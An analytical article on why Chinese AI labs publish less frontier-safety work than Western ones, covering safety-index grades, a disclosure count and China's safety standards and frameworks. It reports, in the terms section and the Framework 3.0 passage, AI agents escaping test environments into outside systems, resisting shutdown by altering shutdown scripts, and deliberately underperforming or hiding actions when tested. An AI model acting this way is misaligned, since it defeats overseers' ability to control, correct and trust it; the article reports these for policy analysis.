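# Explaining the Frontier-Safety Gap Between Chinese and Western AI Labs

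## What the gap is and six explanations of it

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models, but they have published much less than the leading Western companies about the catastrophic harm such models could cause. By the mid-2020s, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had a public policy on the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and published safety testing reports with its major releases. Most Chinese models came out with neither. A supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a review that an international group of experts writes for governments, reports that at least twelve companies worldwide had published or announced such a policy by November 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Chinese labs at that time acknowledged the practice of testing for dangerous abilities but had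 not adopted it systematically.

The gap does not exactly follow national borders. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI of the United States and Mistral of France, as well as DeepSeek of China. Late in 2026, DeepSeek and Tencent also published their own frontier-risk documents. The gap to be explained lasted for several years and may now be shrinking.

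### Terms

Frontier safety is work to prevent catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. The harm could come from misuse, as when a terrorist gets a model's help with a biological weapon, or from loss of control, when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot reliably stop or correct. The known incidents that point toward loss of control are small. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) traces the latest round of alarm about AI safety to that incident.

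A safety framework is a document stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Typically the developer picks a threshold, such as the point where a model could give a novice real help in making a pathogen, tests its models at intervals, and promises stronger safeguards or a halt if one crosses the threshold. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). They differ in how often the developer tests, how much margin it leaves below the threshold, and whether its last resort is to pause development or delete the model.

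The tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether a model can give serious help with threats such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. For example, testers might have a model attack a simulated company network and record how far it gets. A system card is the report a developer issues with a particular model, describing its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. It gives outsiders some way to check whether the developer kept the promises in its framework for that model.

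A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) recounts how Chinese labs turned to open weights as they scrambled to catch up after late 2022, when the United States restricted chip exports in October and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found that most of these labs now publish their weights. Open weights make testing before release more important, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the model.

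The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security", including state security. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of field reports from the World AI Conference in Shanghai, that in Chinese debate the word has more often meant public safety and social stability than runaway AI, though they saw signs of change there. A Chinese company can therefore do a lot of work on *anquan* that a Western reader would not recognise as frontier safety. For China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), researchers asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek returned stock text about the government's care for ethnic traditions and named no programmes. Sample questions for testing Chinese models put Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national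 unity", so these answers were safe by that standard.

### The companies

Nine Chinese developers matter most here. Alibaba (online shopping and the Qwen models), Tencent (games and the WeChat messaging app), ByteDance (TikTok) and Baidu (search) are large internet firms that also build AI. The other five are younger and focus almost entirely on AI: DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models rattled American stock markets in early 2025; Moonshot, which makes Kimi; Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models; MiniMax; and StepFun. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models.

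### What companies publish and what they do

The gap between Chinese and Western labs can mean two things. The disclosure gap is the difference in what the developers publish about frontier safety, and the practice gap is the difference in what they do about it, whether or not they publish it. Most of the available figures concern disclosure, because outsiders can count documents but cannot observe a company's internal testing.

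A lab's failure to publish safety work is weak evidence that it did none. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that DeepSeek had evaluated its models' frontier risks but had not published the results. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, attribute such silence partly to Beijing's own caution, which leads companies to keep information about AI risk confidential. The sourcing is thin and DeepSeek could not be reached, so the story makes private testing plausible but does not show how thorough it was.

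Counts of documents have the same problem. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, could find published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 Chinese releases, but acknowledges that the companies may have run tests privately. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers thirty AI agents and found safety frameworks for half of them, but for only one of the five from China-incorporated companies. It adds that the Chinese companies' compliance "may simply not be documented publicly".

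The inference can also fail the other way, because a company may publish a good framework and follow it loosely. Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary. The supplement to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study that found AI companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly, doing best on watermarks and other markers of a file's origin and worst on protecting their model weights from theft.

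A company's silence is still some evidence, because nobody outside can check a test that it keeps secret, and a company with reassuring results usually has a reason to publish them. Third-party evaluations, which are safety tests designed and run by an organisation other than the developer, are better evidence about practice. A recent example is the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. DeepSeek paid for the assessment but did not review or revise it. Such tests are recent and few, though, and for most Chinese models outsiders have little beyond the published record.

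### Six explanations

People have offered six explanations of the gap. They are compatible, and some people hold more than one. Each implies predictions that could be false, and the cases that follow test them.

**The state defines safety.** Chinese companies take safety seriously, on this explanation, but the government defines it for them, and catastrophic risk is a small part of that definition. Before launching a public generative-AI service, a company must register it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, a step known as filing (备案). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argues that breaking the content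 rules can jeopardise a company's future business, and that distant catastrophes are hard to prioritise by comparison. Graylin and colleagues heard much the same in Shanghai, where labs generally treated safety as a compliance obligation and seldom as a research priority of their own. In a milder version of the explanation, the podcast host Nathan Labenz guesses in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that both companies and officials see standard-setting as the government's job, so a company that published its own framework would be overstepping. If the state is the cause, companies should publish frontier-risk documents only when regulators ask for them.

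**Price competition and scarce chips.** Chinese labs charge far less for their best products than foreign competitors do, as Luong notes, and they earn little from text chatbots at home. Such companies have few people to spare for safety tests, which bring in no revenue and may delay a launch. American export controls add to the problem, because safety testing uses the same scarce chips as training and serving models. Several people in the Chinese industry told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of computing power are more likely to cut corners. These people have an interest in making that argument because they want the controls lifted, but it may still be true. If money is the cause, richer firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance should publish more than the start-ups.

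**No effective-altruist community.** Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and it funded work on AI risk before most other donors did. Some Western observers think this community and the nonprofits around it gave Western labs their habit of writing about catastrophe, and that China has had nothing like it. Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, says China lacks the kind of nonprofit sector in which a few people with an unpopular idea can find one wealthy patron and pursue it for a decade. He traces essentially the whole Western field of AI safety to the West's nonprofit sector. In China, professors do the comparable work as part of ordinary academic careers. One of them, who had published extensively on AI safety, was surprised to learn from Labenz that Americans compare estimates of the probability of AI doom over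 lunch. If this explanation is right, Western companies with few ties to the movement should publish about as little on catastrophic risk as Chinese companies do.

**Work that outsiders do not see.** Triolo, in Graylin and colleagues, suspects that foreign observers were asking the wrong question when they spent a couple of years looking for China's AI safety institute, since Beijing was spreading the work across a network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies. Labenz reports that such places were producing 50 to 60 papers on frontier AI safety a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023. He found no English-language coverage of the launch of a safety hub at Tsinghua. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invites companies to register their models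 for safety assessments and publicises the results. The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism* (2026) reports that people in the industry say Chinese firms are reducing the risks in their own way. If the work exists and merely goes unnoticed, outsiders who test Chinese models should find them about as well guarded as Western ones.

**Culture.** The same industry insiders object to being judged through a Western lens, and some foreign writers agree that the Western view is peculiar. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that many people in China find warnings of AI doomsday remote and distinctly Western. Its reporter, Lily Kuo, imagines that Beijing would respond to a rogue AI by cutting its power, shutting down the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. Thompson (2026), in *How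 China Thinks About AI*, collected similar views from specialists. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told him that Americans, unlike China's leaders, fit every development into a story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human experts in all fields. Jordan Schneider, who edits the newsletter ChinaTalk, attributed the American outlook partly to the science fiction that American engineers read when they were young. A narrower version of this explanation concerns belief more than culture. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not the far more powerful systems that most alarm Western researchers. Chinese scientists grew up in the same culture as the companies' founders, so if culture is the cause, the scientists should be about as unworried.

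**A lag in capability.** Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the electronics maker Huawei, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the risks that American companies debate. He said its developers might have to speed up before they could "also feel the risks"; Thorbecke, who quotes him, thinks that speeding up is the wrong answer. Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind their competitors, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). A major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, another of Thompson's interviewees, says Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow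 the safety work that American labs do first. If the lag is the cause, the developers with the strongest Chinese models should be the first to publish. If money were the cause, the order would be different, since DeepSeek and Moonshot have built some of the strongest Chinese models with far smaller businesses than Alibaba's or Tencent's.

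## Two measurements: the AI Safety Index and a count of 857 Chinese releases

Most of the six explanations imply something about which companies publish and which don't, and two measurements from 2026 give a rough comparison. For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of experts graded nine developers, six Western and three Chinese. SemiAnalysis counted the safety results that nine Chinese developers have published since 2021. Neither measurement covers the frontier-risk documents that DeepSeek and Tencent published late in the year, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June and SemiAnalysis counted releases only up to 15 September.

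### How the reviewers graded the companies

The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose companies mainly by their models' rankings on a public leaderboard in April 2026. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition, although it had no model near the top ten at the time.

Its staff then gathered evidence on 37 indicators from system cards, research papers, policy documents, interviews, news reports and outside benchmarks. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, and this was xAI's first refusal since the index began.

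The indicators fall into six domains. Risk assessment (six indicators) covers a company's testing of its flagship models for dangerous capabilities, including tests by outsiders. Safety frameworks (four) covers the quality of its published policy. Existential safety (four) covers its plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. Current harms (nine) covers benchmark scores, privacy, military use and the company's response to serious incidents. Governance and accountability (four) is mostly about whistleblower protection. Information sharing (ten) ranges from whether the company publishes its chatbot's system prompt to its stance on regulation.

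Seven reviewers read the evidence, among them Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an institute for AI safety and governance in Beijing. They gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, against a fixed standard. The Future of Life Institute converted the letters into numbers (4.3 for an A+, 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, and so on down to 0 for an F), averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averaged the six domains. Each domain counts equally, so the four existential-safety indicators together have the same weight as the ten on information sharing. Within a domain, the reviewers decided which indicators mattered most.

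| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Winter 2025 grade | Existential safety | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | F | C- |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | F | C- |
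| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | F |

An average has to reach a grade's number to earn the letter, so OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, just short of the 2.3 for a C+. (One passage in the index still lists it as a C+.)

### Three companies and everyone else

The six Western companies average 1.54 and the three Chinese companies 0.74. Nearly all of this gap comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which average 2.32. Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, 0.03 above the Chinese companies. Grading one Chinese company a third of a letter higher in two of the six domains would have reversed that difference.

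An average of three companies depends heavily on which three are included. Mistral is probably there because of the rule about continents, and DeepSeek stayed in through a special exception. Without those two, Meta and xAI average 0.99 and Z.ai and Alibaba average 0.88, still much closer to each other than either pair is to 2.32. If Meta is dropped instead of Mistral, xAI and Mistral average 0.49, below the Chinese companies.

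The phrase "Chinese and Western labs" fits the index poorly. People who use it usually have in mind the top three companies, two in San Francisco and one in London, and assume the whole West shares their habits. In the index, the divide is between those three and the other six. An explanation has to cover both why the three put so much more on record than the others and why none of them is Chinese. Beijing's regulators, American chip controls and Chinese culture might explain why no Chinese company is among the leaders, but they cannot explain why xAI and Mistral also trail the top three.

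Three Western firms and three Chinese firms can have almost the same average score for different reasons. xAI has a published framework, but the reviewers thought its thresholds were not binding, and they marked it down for reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to make sexual images of minors. Mistral has no framework, and its leaders tend to play down frontier risk. The reviewers said the Chinese companies largely leave that risk to the government.

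The division is clearest in existential safety, the domain closest to loss of control. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ there, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six an F. An F covers any average below 0.7, so it can include different scores. Mistral's overall score was 0.33, but it would have been below 0.17 if its five Fs had all been zeros. The reviewers still found little in any of the six that they could call a strategy for controlling very advanced AI, though they welcomed Meta's first steps.

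The panel found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the top three companies, which it ranked above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers. Each of the three earned a C+ in risk assessment for documented testing, use of outside testers and rewards for people who report flaws. But no company in the index had run a controlled experiment on how much its flagship model helps people do harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests.

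Among the leaders, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Russell says on the Future of Life Institute's website that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The gap between leaders and followers can therefore close because the leaders do less, and measuring only the gap would not show this.

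### Changes since winter 2025

The previous edition, from December 2025, covered all nine companies except Mistral. The same three already led the rest, while Meta, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek each received a D and Alibaba a D-. Meta ranked sixth, below one of the Chinese companies.

Six months later, Meta had risen to a D+ and fourth place, the only company whose grade went up. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and from a D to an F. DeepSeek also fell from a D to an F, Z.ai slipped to a D-, and a third Chinese company did not move. The direction of change in the lower group did not follow nationality, since Meta and xAI are both American.

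Small grade changes between editions may come from the measurement itself. The institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, one on serious incidents and one on military use, and the review panel changed slightly, with Robert Trager of Oxford as its new member. These changes could easily explain OpenAI's drop from a C+ to a C, but DeepSeek's drop is too large. A D means a score of at least 1.0, so DeepSeek lost more than half a point overall, and the new indicators are in a single domain that makes up a sixth of the total. To lose that much through current harms alone, DeepSeek would have needed something close to an A in that domain in December.

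### How fair the index is

Chinese companies complain that critics judge them through a Western lens, and the list of indicators gives them some grounds. Five of the ten information-sharing indicators ask whether a company has

- reported to a voluntary scheme run by the G7 countries,
- signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI,
- signed the safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit,
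- answered the institute's own survey, or
- endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Scores in the safety-frameworks domain are based on documents, so a company without a framework scores almost nothing, however careful its engineers are. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework in June, and reviewers gave them marks mainly for having signed commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba got slightly more for having safety teams.

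The Future of Life Institute has tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a short account of Chinese law and standards for each domain, so that they can compare a Chinese company's conduct with the rules it works under. It does the same for the EU code and for new laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so by 2026 part of what looked like voluntary openness by Western companies was preparation for legal duties.

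The scores are a better defence than these adjustments. If the indicators rewarded firms for being Western, Mistral, a French company under EU law, should not have finished last. Information sharing has the most Western indicators, yet Z.ai and Alibaba got a D there, the same as xAI and better than Mistral. The Chinese companies' worst results, straight Fs, were in risk assessment and existential safety. Existential safety is arguably a Western preoccupation. Graylin and colleagues expect proposals about loss of control to get little support from Chinese authorities, and see more promise in joint work to stop people using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks. But risk assessment is largely about whether companies test for that kind of misuse, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all failed it.

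All five companies that answered the survey rank above all four that did not. Answering may have raised their scores, or companies with more to show may be more likely to answer. Z.ai, which answered, finished only one hundredth of a point above Alibaba, which did not. Z.ai also scored lower in governance, with an F to Alibaba's D-, although nearly half of the survey questions were about whistleblowing, a governance topic. This is a crude comparison, but it suggests that answering did not help Z.ai much.

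The objection that the index measures disclosure rather than safety is harder to answer. The institute concedes that it cannot easily separate disclosure from practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Its advice to the Chinese companies shows how little information it had. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek receive the same three recommendations, word for word: publish a full safety framework, go beyond "passive deference to regulation", and set up a whistleblower policy. The institute adds that their ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. That fits the explanation that the state defines safety for its companies, but it also means the scores may be better evidence about China than about the three firms.

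The current harms domain relies less on companies' own documents. It includes four sets of benchmarks that outsiders run on the models, along with lawsuits and other public incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba received a C- in this domain, a third of a letter below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta, xAI and Mistral. The reviewers said Alibaba's benchmark results were stronger than they had expected. In risk assessment, where companies have to document their own testing, Z.ai and Alibaba received an F, while the leaders received a C+.

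Chinese models may be better guarded on ordinary safety than their published documentation suggests, but this does not carry over to frontier safety. The benchmarks mostly concern things like fairness, honesty and refusing harmful requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind lost ground partly because of lawsuits that blame chatbots for users' deaths. A company can do well on all of this without ever having checked whether its model could help someone build a weapon. DeepSeek did badly on the benchmarks too.

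Finally, the index covers only three of the nine most important Chinese developers: Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The average of 0.74 therefore excludes Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun.

### The count of 857 releases

SemiAnalysis covered all nine. It published the count in October 2026 in *Beijing will not pace the frontier*, together with a review of 102 expert texts. The title suggests that the firm was arguing for a position, but others can check the count.

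According to China Economic Review, the researchers checked 857 models that the nine companies had released since 2021 for a published safety-evaluation result that they could match to the specific model. They found one for 31 releases, or 3.6%, and it was available at or before launch for only nine, or 1.1%. They found no safety disclosure for 813. For the other 13, the company had presumably published something on safety, but no result that the researchers could match to the model.

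The launch-day figure is more informative. In 22 of the 31 cases, the result came out after the model did. A late result can still lead to a fix if the model stays on the company's servers, but with open weights it comes too late for every copy already downloaded.

SemiAnalysis also separated the large internet companies from the start-ups. Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu published results for 11 of their 540 releases, or 2.0%. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun did so for 20 of 317, or 6.3%. If money were the main obstacle, the internet companies should have had the higher rate. Their rate is lower partly because they release more models, an average of 135 each against 63 for a start-up, but they also published fewer results per company, just under three against four. The index shows a similar pattern, though less clearly. Alibaba scored higher than DeepSeek but no better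 than Z.ai, despite its far greater resources. The totals do not show whether one or two start-ups account for most of the 20.

### What a count can and cannot establish

The count of 857 overstates the number of distinct models, because developers commonly release a model as a family, in several sizes, with compressed versions for smaller computers and special versions for coding or images. If a company tests the largest member of a family and publishes the result, a rule that requires a match to a specific model would presumably leave the smaller ones uncredited. If, for illustration, the average family had ten members, the 857 releases would amount to about 86 families. The 31 results would then cover 36% of families, compared with 3.6% of releases, provided each result belonged to a different family. Even on this generous assumption, the nine launch-day results would cover only about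 a tenth of the families.

There is also a case for counting every variant. People download the small versions as well as the large ones, and a compressed or specialised model does not always keep its parent's safeguards. A developer that tests one model in a family still has to show that the result holds for the others.

The starting date lowers the percentage too. OpenAI published its GPT-4 system card in March 2023, and such reports were rare anywhere before then, so a count that begins in 2021 includes about two years in which most Western releases would also have lacked one. A year-by-year series, unlike a single total for almost six years, would show whether Chinese companies were catching up as their models improved.

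The count's most serious weakness is that nobody has counted Western releases by the same rule, so the 3.6% figure measures disclosure among Chinese companies but not the precise size of any gap with Western ones. Anthropic, which releases few models and issues a system card with each major one, would probably score very high. Google and Meta also release many small and specialised models, so their percentages could be surprisingly low. Judging by its index grades, Mistral might look much like a Chinese company. The index relies on judgment but applies the same indicators to every company, so it is better for comparing Chinese firms with Western ones, while the count is better for comparing Chinese firms with one another.

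The 3.6% figure (31 releases) may overstate how many releases had a published dangerous-capability evaluation. The rule, as reported, counts any safety-evaluation result, so a score for refusing offensive requests would apparently qualify.

Besides private tests, the count misses some public ones because their results can't be matched to a specific model. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, released evaluations of 15 models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four of Zhipu's GLM models. According to ChinAI, it rated one as a controllable risk, three as low and nine as medium, so the other two presumably rated higher. The institute reports most of its results anonymously, so outsiders can learn that it found some models risky but usually not which ones.

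Any estimate of how much private testing lies behind the 813 blanks is therefore a judgment. Graylin and colleagues describe Chinese labs that treat safety as an obligation to regulators. Such labs would have little reason to run tests that no regulator requires, which suggests that most of the blanks mean no testing was done, though the July 2025 evaluations suggest that some of these releases were tested privately. The distinction hardly matters to anyone deciding whether to build on one of these models, because they cannot see private results.

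## China's safety rules and what they ask of developers

If Chinese labs treat safety mainly as a duty to the regulator, the regulator's rules should explain much of what the labs do and don't do. The basic regulation is the 2023 Interim Measures. These govern generative-AI services directly, and technical standards fill in the practical detail, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The most relevant standard is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025 and supports filing, testing and evaluation.

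This standard is officially optional, but a company that wants the regulator to accept its filing has good reason to follow it. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, thinks it unclear how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while companies compete so hard and release models so quickly. About forty organisations drafted the text, including four of the nine main developers (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax), so this definition of safety came from industry as well as the state.

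### One model's path to launch

The standard applies mainly to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which describes almost any general chatbot a start-up might offer to the Chinese public.

The company's duties begin with its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, data vendor or open dataset, it must check a random sample, and it may not collect from the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. After collection, it must check another sample, then filter all the data before training. Data labelers must be trained and pass an assessment, and they may not review their own work. A second person must approve every item labeled for safety training.

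Then the company tests the model. An earlier version of the requirements, which CSET also translated, has separate sections on a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a bank of questions for checking refusals. According to a commercial guide by Tech Jacks Solutions, the current standard requires at least 10,000 keywords and 2,000 test questions. The standard lists 31 risks, so 2,000 questions spread evenly would be about 65 for each.

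The questions should be able to draw a risky answer out of the model. The company samples the answers, and at least 90% of the sample must be free of all 31 risks. The standard suggests testing again whenever the company updates the model. To prevent too much caution, it also requires the model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to elicit illegal content, and to answer all others.

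The company writes its own safety assessment and submits it with supporting material, including its keyword list and test questions. The cyberspace office in its province reviews the file first, followed by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in Beijing.

Companies therefore do much of the checking themselves. A researcher at a government internet-policy institute describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators do spot checks, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's state radio network. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, concedes in the same report that China still lacks regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards. Under the standard, companies are already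 supposed to audit their open-source components and look for backdoors in their models, so few independent tests exist even for some current duties.

### The 31 risks

An appendix to the standard lists the risks that test questions have to cover. They fall into five groups.

| Group | Risks | Share of list | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "core socialist values" | 8 | 26% | Subversion, separatism, damage to the national image, promotion of terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity |
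| Discrimination | 9 | 29% | By ethnicity, religion, sex, age, occupation or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 16% | Breach of intellectual property or trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 23% | Harm to health, reputation or privacy |
| Failure to meet the needs of specific services | 2 | 6% | Inaccurate or unreliable answers |

By "illegal and unhealthy" information, the standard mainly means the first four groups, which hold 29 of the 31 risks. The political entries are all in the first group, which makes up about a quarter of the list. Much of the rest is similar to what American social networks moderate. Conventus Law, writing about a draft, notes that the list generally matches China's existing rules on online content, which suggests that officials applied the rules for websites to chatbots.

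None of the 31 entries concerns a catastrophic capability. They all describe faults in a model's answers, rather than what a model might do itself or enable a person to do. The closest entry is the promotion of terrorism or extremism. Instructions for making a nerve agent would probably fail the test under that entry or another, but nothing in the list requires testers to ask for them or to run a dangerous-capability evaluation.

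The 90% pass mark makes sense for a content rule. A biased answer to one hostile question in ten is a nuisance, and the company's filters may catch it before the user reads it. The same pass mark would be useless for questions about weapons. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting at least one dangerous answer.

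The rule on refusals is also poorly suited to preventing serious misuse. Taken literally, it requires a model to answer a question about why a bacterial culture has stopped growing, because the question isn't obviously extreme. The model should usually answer, but a person making a pathogen would need help with many such questions, and the standard provides no way to detect a series of them.

The standard also covers only companies that provide a service to the public, through a chat window, a programming interface or something similar, so it takes effect late in a model's life cycle. It doesn't cover companies that use a powerful model only internally or, apparently, those that only upload open weights for others to run.

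### Framework 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

Official warnings about catastrophe appear in a separate series of documents. National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which drafts China's cybersecurity and AI safety standards, has published a framework on AI risk each September since 2024 with the CAC's guidance. The first, *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), was written to carry out a government initiative on global AI governance.

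Even version 1.0 included a loss-of-control scenario. The committee could not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Version 1.0 also mentioned the danger that AI would make it easier for non-experts to design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

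Version 2.0, from September 2025, went further on both. It added the possibility of a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before the model begins to gather resources, and it made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Sheehan and Singer thought it contained perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training. The committee worried that terrorists could obtain this knowledge when a model looks up outside documents to answer a question. It advised developers to keep sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile data out of training, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

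The framework lists nearly thirty risks. It was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open weights, though the only remedy it offered was more careful assessment of how flaws spread from these models. Sheehan and Singer expected binding rules to keep prioritizing control of political content over the other risks.

TC260 released the latest version on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week. Research institutes and companies worked on it alongside two bodies linked to the regulator, according to the official announcement (新华网, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). Wen Yuheng, a law professor, said in a state television interview that the committee had turned to agents because AI had moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). He said agents and robots each have their own section because what an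 agent does online can now have physical effects.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is much more specific about misbehaving models than Reuters' summaries of the first two versions. It warns that a model pursuing a task may acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A boxed passage gives examples from industry reports:

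- Some models kept working after users told them to shut down, in some cases by altering or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in a test and deliberately did worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some broke out of an isolated test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems.

The third example may refer to the OpenAI agent that reached Hugging Face's systems in July. A Western lab could have put all three examples in a system card. The preface also discusses the prospect of recursively self-improving AI and whether people might become unable to foresee and control the speed and direction of progress.

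The same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The next clause calls preventing safety risks the starting point and the goal of the work, and the sentence then recommends research toward shared norms on catastrophic AI risk. It also calls for regulators to use sandboxes, which are controlled trials in which a company may make mistakes without the usual penalties. That one sentence could be used to support nearly any policy. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both its words and its actions, and the order of priorities in 3.0 gives little reason to revise that judgment.

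*Anquan* has a broad meaning here too. The safety risks in 3.0 include the danger that "certain countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software, which puts American restrictions on China's chip purchases on the same list as a model that lies to its testers.

### What is binding

None of the three frameworks is law. Wen called 3.0 a yardstick that regulators could use to judge a company, and thought that following it might also win customers' trust. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article on an earlier edition, describes a regulator that has not rushed to issue new binding law since its generative-AI rules and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

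| Document | Date | Force | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | 2023 | Binding | Public generative-AI services |
| Standard on labelling | In force September 2025 | Mandatory | Labels and watermarks on AI-made content |
| Basic Safety Requirements | In force November 2025 | Optional on paper, used in filing | The 31 risks |
| Cybersecurity Law, AI clause | Revised 2025 | Binding, but adds no duties for AI developers | General support and oversight of AI |
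| Ethics review measures | April 2026 | Binding | Committees that review AI projects before they start |
| Guidelines on agents | May 2026 | Joint guidelines from the CAC and other agencies | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper agent behaviour |
| Rules on AI companions | In force July 2026 | Binding | Emotional harm and the protection of children |
| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | 2024 to 2026 | Guidance | All AI risks, including loss of control |

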